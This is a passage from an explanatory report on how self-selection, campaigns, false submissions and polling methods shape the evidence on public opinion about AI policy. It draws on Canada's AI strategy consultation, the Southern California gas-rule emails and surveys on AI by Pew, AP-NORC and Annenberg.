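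The 645 people who chose IT made up less than 6% of all respondents. Many of the 9,400 or so who named no sector may also have worked in technology, so the true share could be much higher, but nobody can calculate it from these figures. ISED's web page makes the 35% easy to misread because it mentions "more than 11,000 Canadians" and then lists the sector percentages as if they applied to everyone. Outside professional services, only the technology sector and the arts and entertainment sector reached 15%, and both have an obvious stake in AI. Technology was therefore probably over-represented, but the size of the imbalance is unknown.

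Age and location are easier to compare with the population, though only about 28% of respondents gave either. Of the 3,146 who answered the question about age, 30% were between 35 and 44 and only 5% were 65 or older, compared with about one in five Canadians. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6% of those who gave a location. British Columbia accounted for 20.6%, well above its share of the population. These gaps could partly reflect who chose to answer, since older respondents, for example, may have skipped the age question more often.

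### How the questions affected the answers

Some critics thought the consultation's questions favoured one side. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, complained in its statement *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government had asked "almost nothing about the harms and risks side of the AI equation."

The list of questions largely supports this. Seven of the 26 asked how to commercialise AI or help Canadian AI companies grow, including one about what support would make the country's champions "own the podium". Three dealt with safety and public trust, and another three with security. The word "risks" appeared in two questions. None asked about job losses, effects on the natural environment, or whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly. Respondents still called for regulation, even though, as Scassa pointed out, only one of the consultation's focus areas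 touched on governance and regulation, and only in passing.

Slanted questions can also change who responds. If a form asks how to accelerate the use of AI, someone who opposes wider use may give up on it, while someone who runs an AI company can answer easily. The organisers would have no record of the person who gave up, so the results would not show the effect.

ISED used language models to help summarise the answers, and its summary did not include the number of people who held each view. BetaKit, a technology news site, tried to measure how common the views were by counting keywords. Its journalists took four themes from the official summary, looked for common terms in the responses, and wrote a program to search for them. Terms linked to economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and terms linked to harms in 34.6%. By theme, economic growth appeared in 35%, ethical harms in 32%,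 environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

If the environmental figure is roughly right, many people raised the subject without being asked about it. But keyword counts are crude. BetaKit treated words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of possible concern about harm, so it could have counted a respondent who wrote that Canada worries too much about privacy as worried. "Environment" was among the ten most common word families, but the government used the phrase "business enabling environment" in one of its questions, so some respondents who used the word were probably writing about taxes and investment.

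Even a perfect keyword count would measure only how often people mentioned a topic, and a single entry could mention both growth and harm. Two nearly equal percentages therefore don't show that respondents split into two equal camps. To find out whether they did, BetaKit would have had to work out each person's overall position.

### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Some of the government's strongest critics were missing from the count because they refused to take part. In October 2025 more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. They argued that 30 days was too short for groups with few resources to write an informed response, that the survey used leading language and put business interests first, and that the government's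 expert task force lacked human rights representatives. They wanted the government to extend the deadline to February 2026, rewrite the survey and make the task force more balanced. They also said that experts who had engaged in good faith with an earlier, similarly flawed consultation on an AI bill had "had enough".

Strong views usually make people more likely to respond, but here they kept a group from responding. The direct effect on the percentages was probably small, because the letter's 275 eventual signatories would have made up only a little over 2% of the total if all of them had responded. The effect would be larger if their members and supporters also chose not to respond, which can't be determined from the record.

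The missing arguments may have mattered more. The signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections, women's shelters, disability and immigrant groups, and academics who study surveillance. Some of them could have described harms that few other respondents had seen firsthand.

The signatories then organised their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) announced its launch in January 2026 and invited anything from the results of a neighbourhood discussion to a detailed expert analysis. The organisers offered background material and optional questions for people with different levels of knowledge. They also encouraged "micro-consultations", in which a local group met, discussed AI and wrote a joint submission. The organisers extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March, which gave people over two months to respond.

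The People's Consultation on AI drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). They came from groups such as the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association, which asked for mandatory human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and a Vancouver group of parents worried about AI in schools. Several submissions raised job losses. In the mailing-list post *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*, Marita (2026), a member of one of the participating groups, counts 12 micro-consultations. Marita browsed some of the submissions and noted that many made similar points about regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright.

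The similarity is unsurprising, because the People's Consultation was also self-selected. Its launch statement said that the government had failed to consult meaningfully and that AI was already having many negative effects. It quoted about twenty supporters, nearly all of them critical of the government's approach or of how companies and public bodies use AI. People enthusiastic about AI could have sent submissions but had little reason to. The organisers' letter to ministers fairly described the submissions as views missing from the official consultation, but the submissions can't show how common those views were.

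Combining the two consultations wouldn't produce a balanced sample either. One had more than 11,300 respondents and the other had 65 submissions, some written by groups of unknown size, so any combined result would depend on how an analyst weighted them.

### How filtering removes individuals

Researchers who study consultation records usually discard some responses, which can greatly change the apparent mix of respondents. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence people cite when they comment on American AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 calls by ten federal agencies. All the calls were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

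Tran and colleagues then removed comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that these rarely contain much substance. This eliminated 10,452 comments, or 76% of the total, of which individuals had written 8,327. They had no information on who sent the other 2,125, but nearly all of those were form comments, typically a paragraph long. After they also dropped near-identical comments and files without readable text, 2,664 comments remained.

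Individuals sent at least 61% of the original comments. Businesses were the largest group in the final set, with 709 comments, so individuals can have sent no more than about 27% of that set, and organisations wrote most of it.

The filter suited Tran and colleagues' question because one-paragraph comments seldom cite anything. Even among the remaining comments, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work most often, but they found that self-citation varied more between organisations than between types of organisation. Thirty-eight commenters, spread across businesses, universities, civil society groups and trade associations, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

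Keeping only long comments would be a poor choice for a study of what respondents wanted. An artist who opposes the use of copyrighted work for training can say so in three sentences. A company with a policy department can fill ten pages. The filter therefore favours respondents with time, money and practice, who already find it easier to respond.

Carvão and colleagues filtered much less strictly, keeping 95% of the responses to the Action Plan call, compared with the 19% that Tran and colleagues kept across their 40 calls. They told their language model to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague. One rejected commenter asked for data centres in Utah, and another called AI a scam that "has no place in the future of America". Neither made a detailed policy proposal, but the second expressed a clear opinion. If blunt rejection of AI is more common than blunt enthusiasm among short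 comments, even this mild filter makes respondents look more favourable to AI than they were.

### What the records leave out

Consultation records identify organisations far more clearly than they describe people. An individual's submission may carry only a name, or no name, and the label "individual" covers a retired teacher, a professional illustrator and an AI engineer. Carvão and colleagues found that their software had classified a comment as coming from Big Tech when a Microsoft engineer had sent it in a personal capacity, so they moved it to Civil Society. Neither label is fully accurate, because the engineer wasn't speaking for Microsoft but was hardly a typical member of the public.

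Few governments ask respondents about personal characteristics. Colombia was unusual in collecting sex, ethnicity and disability status, but it had only 73 respondents, most of them academics, so their answers were weak evidence about the wider population. Canada asked for age and location, but most people left both blank. The French platform Make.org ran a consultation before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and its headline total of 11,661 participants does not show who they were.

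Better forms would help officials see which groups were missing and try to reach them. But even if officials knew every respondent's age, region and occupation, they still wouldn't know what people who didn't respond think, so weighting can't correct the count either.

The signatories of the Canadian letter are a rare case of people who chose not to respond to a consultation and explained why. They could explain because they had followed the consultation closely and felt strongly about it. Most Canadians who didn't respond had probably never heard of it and left no record of their views.

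## Organised campaigns and false submissions

An organisation can shift the result of an open consultation by giving people on one side a reason to respond or an easier way to do so. In the invented country again, 50 million adults are evenly split over a proposal on AI training. If one adult in 10,000 on each side responds unprompted, the government receives 2,500 responses in favour and 2,500 against. A group that opposes the proposal then emails its 200,000 members, and the email prompts 5% of them, or 10,000 people, to respond when they otherwise wouldn't have. The government now has 15,000 responses, 83% of them opposed, though the group prompted only one in 2,500 of the proposal's opponents to respond.

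The percentage of objections would be the same whether the group's members wrote their own submissions, they all sent a text the group wrote for them, or the group ignored them and filed 10,000 objections under names from a bought mailing list. In the last case, perhaps none of the 10,000 people named hold the view.

### Three ways to inflate a count

The mildest method is mobilisation. A group tells people that a consultation is open, explains what is at stake and perhaps suggests some points, and those people write to the government in their own words. Their submissions may share arguments and a few phrases, and many may arrive soon after the group sends its newsletter.

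Template responses reduce the effort of taking part. *Don't Roll Back Public Comments*, a web page run by the American environmental group Food & Water Watch, provides a finished letter to the Environmental Protection Agency. The letter objects to a plan to drop the federal requirement for public participation in some air-pollution permits, and it includes the docket number under which the agency files comments. Visitors type in their name and address, and the software inserts them below the text. For a consultation with a questionnaire, organisers can instead circulate a suggested answer to each question.

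A false submission is sent under the name of someone who never agreed to it. The sender needs only a list of real names and addresses. The people on the list don't have to hold the view expressed or even know about the consultation.

Mobilisation and templates raise the response ratio, so the formulas for self-selection still apply to them. The formulas don't apply to false submissions, because Meng's identity assumes accurate records and false submissions record people as taking part when they did not.

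| | What the organiser supplies | Does the named person hold the view? | Typical trace | Another possible cause of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | Publicity and suggested points | Yes | Shared arguments and a burst of responses | A news story or an approaching deadline |
| Template response | The text | Usually, though perhaps not every sentence of it | Near-identical wording | People copying from the same article |
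| False submission | The text and the name | Unknown | Named people who deny taking part | People forgetting that they clicked a button |

Campaign messages and false submissions can be hard to tell apart. Someone may tick a box on a petition site that lets the organiser send messages on their behalf, and a year later sincerely deny having written to anyone. Whether the message was false depends on the wording next to the box.

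### Campaigns in consultations on AI

Some of the best-documented campaigns come from creative workers. The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!*, a post on an artists' rights site, urged musicians, songwriters and other creators to answer a White House request for information on AI regulation before its October 2025 deadline. The post set out four demands, including disclosure of training data and an enforceable way to opt out, but it gave readers no template and told them to speak from their own experience.

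The Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters, gave its members a text to use in a federal call for comments on AI and copyright. According to Digiday's *Can AI analyses about AI content reveal anything about AI and copyright?*, more than 400 of roughly 10,000 comments came from guild members, many of whom seemed to have pasted in the text. IV.AI, the company that analysed the comments for Digiday, classed 74% of all the comments as negative. Guild members sent about 4% of the total, so their template can't explain much of the negative share, though other groups may also have circulated texts.

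Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments that almost certainly share a source. Both writers call themselves "an everyday American", describe years of hard work, and accuse OpenAI and Google of threatening thousands of people by seeking exceptions to copyright law. The version from a skilled artist refers to middle-class jobs, while the one from the owner of a small animation business refers to small businesses. Either the organisers wrote a text for each audience or the commenters adapted a single one. In Britain, more than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses to the consultation on AI and copyright used template letters, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* (2025).

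A campaign may also help explain why so many individuals raised copyright in response to the American AI Action Plan call, but IAPP's *AI in every home* does not identify an organiser. Illustrators who had read the same news could have raised the same concern independently.

In Canada, a civil-liberties campaign ran alongside the official consultation. OpenMedia's *Stop Canada’s “Buy Now, Regret Later” AI Future* lets visitors edit a prewritten letter demanding AI regulation and send it to their member of parliament. The government's count doesn't include these letters, but an MP who received many of them could easily overestimate how many constituents agreed. OpenMedia also cites more than 3,000 responses from its own community, collected in August 2025, and concludes that "Canadians are deeply worried" about harms it says the government keeps sidelining. These respondents were also self-selected,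 and all came from the group's own followers.

AI-safety groups use similar tools. ControlAI campaigns about the risk of human extinction from advanced AI, and its *Write to your representative* page provides a finished email for people to copy and send to their representatives. In the online discussion *Respond to the UK government's 'AI growth lab' regulatory sandbox consultation*, a participant proposed that a small team from PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, draft a response to a British plan for testing AI products under modified rules. That response would add one to the count of submissions if the team sent it jointly, but one per person if each member sent a copy.

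The known efforts on the technology industry's side of the Action Plan call look different. Andrews's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reports that Google and OpenAI each argued that they could train models on copyrighted works under fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. A coalition, AI Progress (2025), sent a letter stressing that existing copyright law is important for innovation. AI Progress is a 501(c)(4), a kind of American non-profit that may lobby and generally need not name its donors publicly. The government's archive lists its letter under the name of Avoq, a Washington public affairs firm, which suggests that Avoq filed it.

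A coalition is counted as one organisation, however many companies back it. An open letter, such as the one in which members of Hollywood opposed Google and OpenAI, is counted as one submission. The submissions in a template campaign share identical text, which makes the campaign much easier to find than a coalition's backers, so the documented cases are poor evidence about which side organises more.

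### The Southern California emails

A dispute over gas heaters provides the best-documented recent warning about false submissions. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two proposed rules. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heating equipment and charged fees on gas appliances. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech.

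Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, a Washington firm that sells advocacy software. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying company whose clients include the parent of Southern California Gas, a public opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people in its database of advocates. If 20,000 of them agreed to send a message, the response rate was about 4% and the messages were ordinary template emails.

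Agency staff had doubts about the comments. Multiple messages in different people's names had come from a single CiviClick address. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent letters and three said they knew nothing about them.

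The denials are serious, but they can't show what share of the 20,000 emails were false. Of the 172 people, anywhere from 3 to 170 could have never agreed. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share who never agreed would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since someone who discovers a strange letter in their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The agency said it could not reach a definitive conclusion. The shared address proves little by itself, because a platform that sends messages with people's permission could leave the same trace.

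CiviClick denies sending messages without people's consent. Takemura reports that Clevinger has also denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the firm offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation before Clevinger's denial, and CiviClick had not answered repeated requests for comment. The republished headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it was unclear how the campaign had used AI.

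The rules also had many genuine opponents. Klink pointed to almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. About 250 people joined the board meeting, with speakers on both sides. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a post by a supporter of the rules who watched the meeting, reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. No one knows how many of those citizens were only names on emails, or whether the vote would have gone the other way without them.

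### False names before and after language models

People filed false comments in public consultations long before chatbots could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, consulted on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and received millions of comments. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that used the names of dead people, as well as comments that used living people's identities without permission. Comments in dead people's names are unusually strong evidence of false filing, because a living person who denies commenting may have forgotten doing so. The New York Attorney General later found false comments on both sides of the dispute.

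Similar complaints have since arisen in local energy disputes. Takemura writes that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules in a campaign run by another firm, Speak4. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked prosecutors to investigate both Californian campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Astroturfing means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company had funded a group fighting the Bay Area's heat pump rule. Officials in Ohio have received seemingly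 fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

Many of the people who uncovered these cases support cleaner energy, and the Sierra Club had backed the Californian rules. They had more reason to look for fraud among opponents than allies. Their findings are good evidence that false submissions still happen, but they don't reliably show who sends most of them.

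### How duplicate detection works

Tran and colleagues used a typical method to find duplicates in 40 American calls related to AI. Their software removed formatting, extra spaces and capital letters, then flagged any two comments on the same call whose text matched exactly. For the rest, it calculated how many single characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one comment into the other:

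similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length of the two texts)

Suppose two comments are each 1,000 characters long, and 950 of them match in the same order. Turning one comment into the other takes 50 deletions and 50 insertions. That is 100 edits for a combined length of 2,000 characters, so the similarity is 0.95. The software flagged every pair above 0.90. The researchers read all 47 near-duplicate pairs it found and confirmed that the differences were trivial, such as a changed name or a few missing sentences.

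The 47 pairs do not measure how common templates are in consultations on AI, because Tran and colleagues left out comments under two pages long, and most template responses are probably short. Searching a full record would take much more work, since 10,000 comments form about 50 million pairs.

Language models weaken this method because they can express the same objection in thousands of different ways. If a model rewords a comment so that only 600 of its 1,000 characters still line up with the original, the similarity falls to 0.60, and the software misses it. Lowering the threshold can produce false matches, because any two English texts share many letters in the same order, so even unrelated comments score well above zero.

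Software can compare meanings instead. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and flag near-duplicates that a single entity has generated to influence a rule. Grouping by meaning would catch the reworded objections, but it would also group them with comments from artists who had independently decided that AI companies should pay for training data. An agency usually needs evidence from outside the text to establish that a single entity wrote a group of comments.

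South Coast staff examined the messages' language patterns and metadata, such as when and where each was sent, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Metadata can link messages that share no wording, though a careful sender can vary it too. Officials can check directly by asking the named people whether they sent the messages, but fewer than 3% of those the agency contacted replied. Officials could estimate the share of false submissions with a reasonable margin of error by drawing a few hundred names at random and following up by post and telephone until most had answered.

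Reading the messages may do little to identify those written by AI. In a 2020 experiment, researchers sent about 35,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the other half. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, takes the results as a sign that elected officials can't reliably tell the difference. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

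### Measuring AI-written comments

Few people have measured how much of a consultation record AI wrote. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a test of all 144 comments in two recent FCC proceedings, one of them on satellite regulation. Pangram, an AI-detection program, classified 131 comments as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated, and found some sign of AI in the other 11. (The institute disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written the post.)

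These results are reassuring only about proceedings like these, where most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which had little to gain from sending the same argument thousands of times. The institute expects AI-written comments to appear mainly where organisers want to simulate mass support, and it acknowledges that detectors miss some AI-written comments and wrongly flag some human ones.

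One of the 11 mixed comments also shows why AI-written text is a poor sign that a submission is false. Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company, began its submission with sections on its background and foreign ownership, and Pangram found almost no AI-written text in them. Many of the later sections on technical rules scored above 50%. The submission undoubtedly came from the company, whose lawyers had probably written the important parts themselves and used AI for the routine ones.

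Individuals can also get help from language models. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *The Role of Large Language Models in Public Commenting*, asked participants in an experiment to draft comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and comments written with it were rated higher for quality, but it did not improve participants' understanding of the policy. A polished comment has therefore become weaker evidence that its sender knows the subject, even when the sender is real and sincere.

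Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). A Californian bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore such comments. An agency that used a detector to enforce the bill could reject a comment from a real person who had asked a chatbot for help with their English, and keep a false one that a consultant had typed by hand.

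Verifying that each respondent is a real person who agreed to the message would address the problem of false submissions. South Coast is considering a human-verification step. But the Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer told Planning Magazine that every extra step puts some people off. Those who persist will tend to be the people who care most or have the most practice, so verification could reduce fraud but worsen self-selection.

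### What a campaign reveals about strength of feeling

Organisers with very different aims defend their campaigns in similar terms. The Trichordist complains that artists often learn about a consultation only after the government has decided. Klink argued that the air agency had done a poor job of telling millions of people what its rules would cost, and that CiviClick had made it easy for them to respond. Their general point is sound, because few people read official notices, and without campaigns the respondents to many consultations would be mostly professionals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill to help federal agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments, includes a statement that mass comments are "a vital part of the regulatory process".

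Campaigns can also reveal how strongly people feel, which a yes-or-no question does not measure. Suppose 60% of adults mildly favour a policy that would save them a few pounds a year, and 5% oppose it because they would lose much of their income. An official might reasonably give the 5% extra weight, and these opponents' readiness to organise is evidence of how much they stand to lose. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who introduced SB 1159, argues that commenting has always taken some effort, which helps officials see what matters to the public, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero.

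A response is stronger evidence of commitment when it takes more effort to give. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists, asked supporters to attend a hearing on AB 412, a Californian bill on AI and copyright, and "overwhelm the mic" with 15-second comments. Nobody can make much of an argument in 15 seconds, but attending in person may take most of a day, so a long queue would be good evidence of commitment. Clicking "send" on a prewritten letter is weaker evidence. A false submission shows only that somebody other than the person named on it cared enough to arrange it.

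Even when every response is genuine, the total depends on how many people a campaign contacts as well as how committed they are. If two groups have equally committed members and 4% of each respond to an appeal, the group with 500,000 addresses will generate 20,000 responses and the group with 20,000 will generate 800. The response rate would be a better measure of commitment, but usually only the organiser knows it.

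Strong feeling among respondents also doesn't show how many people agree with them. If all 20,000 emails to the South Coast agency were genuine, about one resident in 850 cared enough to let a message go out in their name. That is useful to know, but most of the other residents could have supported the rules, opposed them or been unaware of them.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests counting form letters as a sign of how prominent an issue is in people's minds, but not as independent technical evidence. That is more sensible than treating them as votes or ignoring them. But the count would still depend on the size of the organisers' mailing lists and could include reworded false submissions. To learn both how many people hold a view and how much they care about it, researchers have to approach people who did not come forward on their own.

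## Random-sample polls on AI and their own gaps

To hear from people who would never answer a consultation, a pollster has to contact them directly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe how the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, does this for its surveys on AI. About once a year, Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90–98% of the population. It posts each household a letter with an advance incentive and asks the adult with the next birthday to join a panel whose members answer surveys regularly. The birthday rule picks someone by chance instead of letting the keenest person in the household volunteer.

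In February 2026 Pew invited 5,854 members of this panel to take a survey on AI, and 5,119 did. Most answered online, but 189 spoke to an interviewer by telephone. Pew offered each person $5 to $15, depending on how hard their group is to reach.

Pew then weighted the answers. Each member started with a weight that offset their chance of selection. For example, Pew had invited every Asian American on the panel so that it could analyse their answers separately, so each of them counted for less in the national total. Pew then adjusted the weights until the sample matched the population on known traits, and trimmed the most extreme weights so that no respondent counted for too much. As with consultations, weighting corrects only for differences linked to the traits used.

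The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, run polls on a similar panel called AmeriSpeak. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), which covers a July poll, recruiters contact randomly chosen households by post, email and telephone and visit some in person. AP-NORC weights responses by how people voted in 2024 as well as by traits such as age and education.

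### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error describes how far chance is likely to move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people evenly split on a question, the usual 95% margin is about 98/√*n* percentage points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. The formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for a sample of that size.

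The centre's published margin is 3.5 points, because weighting makes the result depend more on some respondents than on others. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, which here is 1.67. Dividing the 1,320 respondents by 1.67 gives 790, so chance affects the weighted survey about as much as it would affect a simple random sample of 790 people. Margins are wider for subgroups. AP-NORC's July poll had a margin of 3.7 points for all adults but 8.2 points for political independents.

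A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. It does not account for people the poll leaves out. Pew's target population excludes people in institutions, such as prisons and nursing homes, and both Pew and AP-NORC interview only in English and Spanish. Nonresponse bias, slanted wording and careless answers can also make a result wrong by much more than the margin, and AP-NORC warns that sampling error is only one of many possible sources of error.

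### Opt-in polls described in the same words

Pollsters often describe opt-in samples in nearly the same terms as random ones. CBS News called the respondents to its May 2026 poll on AI and jobs "a nationally representative sample" and gave a margin of error of 2.7 points. YouGov conducted the interviews, and its panel members sign themselves up. Pew also calls its panel nationally representative, but adds that it consists of "randomly selected U.S. adults".

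The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) describes surveys of more than 40,000 Americans on AI and 13 other topics. It refers to "representative samples" and gives a "confidence interval" of 2.9 points for a national survey of 2,509 adults. The respondents came from online opt-in panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege. Nobody knows how likely an adult is to join these panels, so the interval is meaningful only if, after weighting, the people who joined hold the same views as those who didn't.

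The response rates are also easy to misread because they measure different things. The program reports 7.6% for that national survey and 8.8% and 8.9% for two surveys in Colorado, while Pew reports a cumulative rate of 3%. But Pew's figure counts as nonrespondents the households that never joined its panel and the members who later left. AP-NORC's July figure of 7.4% is also cumulative, since 24.9% of households joined the panel and 29.7% of the members invited to this poll completed it. An opt-in panel has no list of people who decided not to join, so the program's 7.6% can describe only people who were already on the panels. The comparable figures are 87% for Pew and 29.7% for AP-NORC.

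A pollster's choice of questions can also affect the overall finding. The program reports that majorities of both parties in Colorado's 8th district agreed on 98 policies, which it presents as evidence of widespread common ground. It had chosen those policies because they drew support from both parties in its earlier surveys. The new surveys can show that the agreement extends to this district, but not how often Democrats and Republicans agree on policy in general.

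### What Americans have told pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew's February survey, which offered four answers, 63% said AI is advancing "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly" (Pew Research Center, 2026). AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question about AI in the United States in late September, soon after leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slow. A YouGov poll for the Economist found that 71% thought it was too fast, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

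People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a September 2026 poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Most also want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, conducted in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much regulation AI should have, 48% answered "much more" and 27% "somewhat more". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

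Far fewer people expect AI regulation to work than want it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Someone who sees only the results on demand for regulation could easily overestimate how much the public trusts regulators.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 1,690 people, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Gallup's 2025 research with SCSP, a think tank focused on technology and national security, also found majorities in favor of testing by independent experts. These figures don't measure how long a delay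 people would accept for testing.

The table gives results from randomly recruited panels in 2026, including the share of people who gave no opinion.

| Poll | Adults | Question, in brief | Main answers | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 5,119 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly | 16% |
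| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | At most about 1% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 5,119 | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 67% not too much or none, 20% some, 5% more than that | 7% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much | 1% |
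| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% state | 33% |

### Why a low response rate need not mean a large bias

As with consultations, a low response rate biases a poll only if taking part is linked to the opinion in question. If only 3% of the people Pew first approached end up in a survey, the other 97% could in principle hold very different views, but the low rate alone does not show that they do.

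A panel weakens the link between people's interest in a subject and their decision to respond, because they join before they know what the questions will be. Pew has recruited members since 2014, and someone who joined in 2018 can't have joined because of a view about ChatGPT. In a consultation, people often respond mainly because of the subject.

Views on AI could have directly influenced who took the February survey, but all but 735 of the 5,854 invited members took it. Among respondents, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Ignoring weighting, the share among all invited members would be 55% if none of the 735 nonrespondents thought so and 68% if all of them did, a majority in either case.

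No such limit exists for recruitment, where Pew lost most people. But the response ratio introduced for consultations shows how strongly people's views would need to be linked to their taking part. For 63% of respondents to hold a view shared by only half of adults, people with that view would have to be 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to join the panel, stay on it and answer. That is far below the ratio of 32 that could have hidden an even split in the British copyright consultation.

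A ratio of 1.7 is possible. The Household Pulse survey also invited people at random and still overestimated vaccination. People who trusted institutions were probably more likely both to answer that survey and to get vaccinated, and trust could affect polls on AI too. If people who distrust universities, pollsters and technology companies throw Pew's letter away, as they may, Pew would underestimate concern about AI.

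Differences between groups give a rough idea of how much an unbalanced panel would skew a poll's results. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. If the sample had contained 5 percentage points too many Democrats and 5 too few Republicans, the national result would have been about 1 point too high. AP-NORC's usual weighting by past vote should remove most of an error like this.

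Enthusiasm for technology is a more obvious worry, because most panel members answer online. The Annenberg survey divides people by how often they used AI in the past month. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used it at all. A sample of only heavy users would have given 63% instead of the actual 68%. The two groups differ more on whether AI will be bad for the United States, with 54% of non-users but only 29% of heavy users expecting a negative impact. If the sample had ten percentage points too many heavy users and ten too few non-users, the share expecting a negative impact would be 2.5 points too low. These calculations assume that the non-users on the panel resemble those who refused to join, which nobody can check from the survey itself.

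Results from separate panels can also be checked against each other. In February, Pew asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, and 40% of respondents expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both. The Annenberg survey that began the same day covered AI's impact on the United States over ten years, and the figures were 42%, 17% and 32%. Such close agreement would be unlikely if chance or a mistake by one research team had badly distorted its results. The two surveys could still share an error, because both miss people who refuse every survey.

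### Answers that move with the question

Bishop's experiment with the non-existent Public Affairs Act showed that many people answer questions about policies they have never considered. A poll can reveal some of this uncertainty by offering "not sure" as an answer. Pew offered it in its question about the pace of AI, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody remained undecided.

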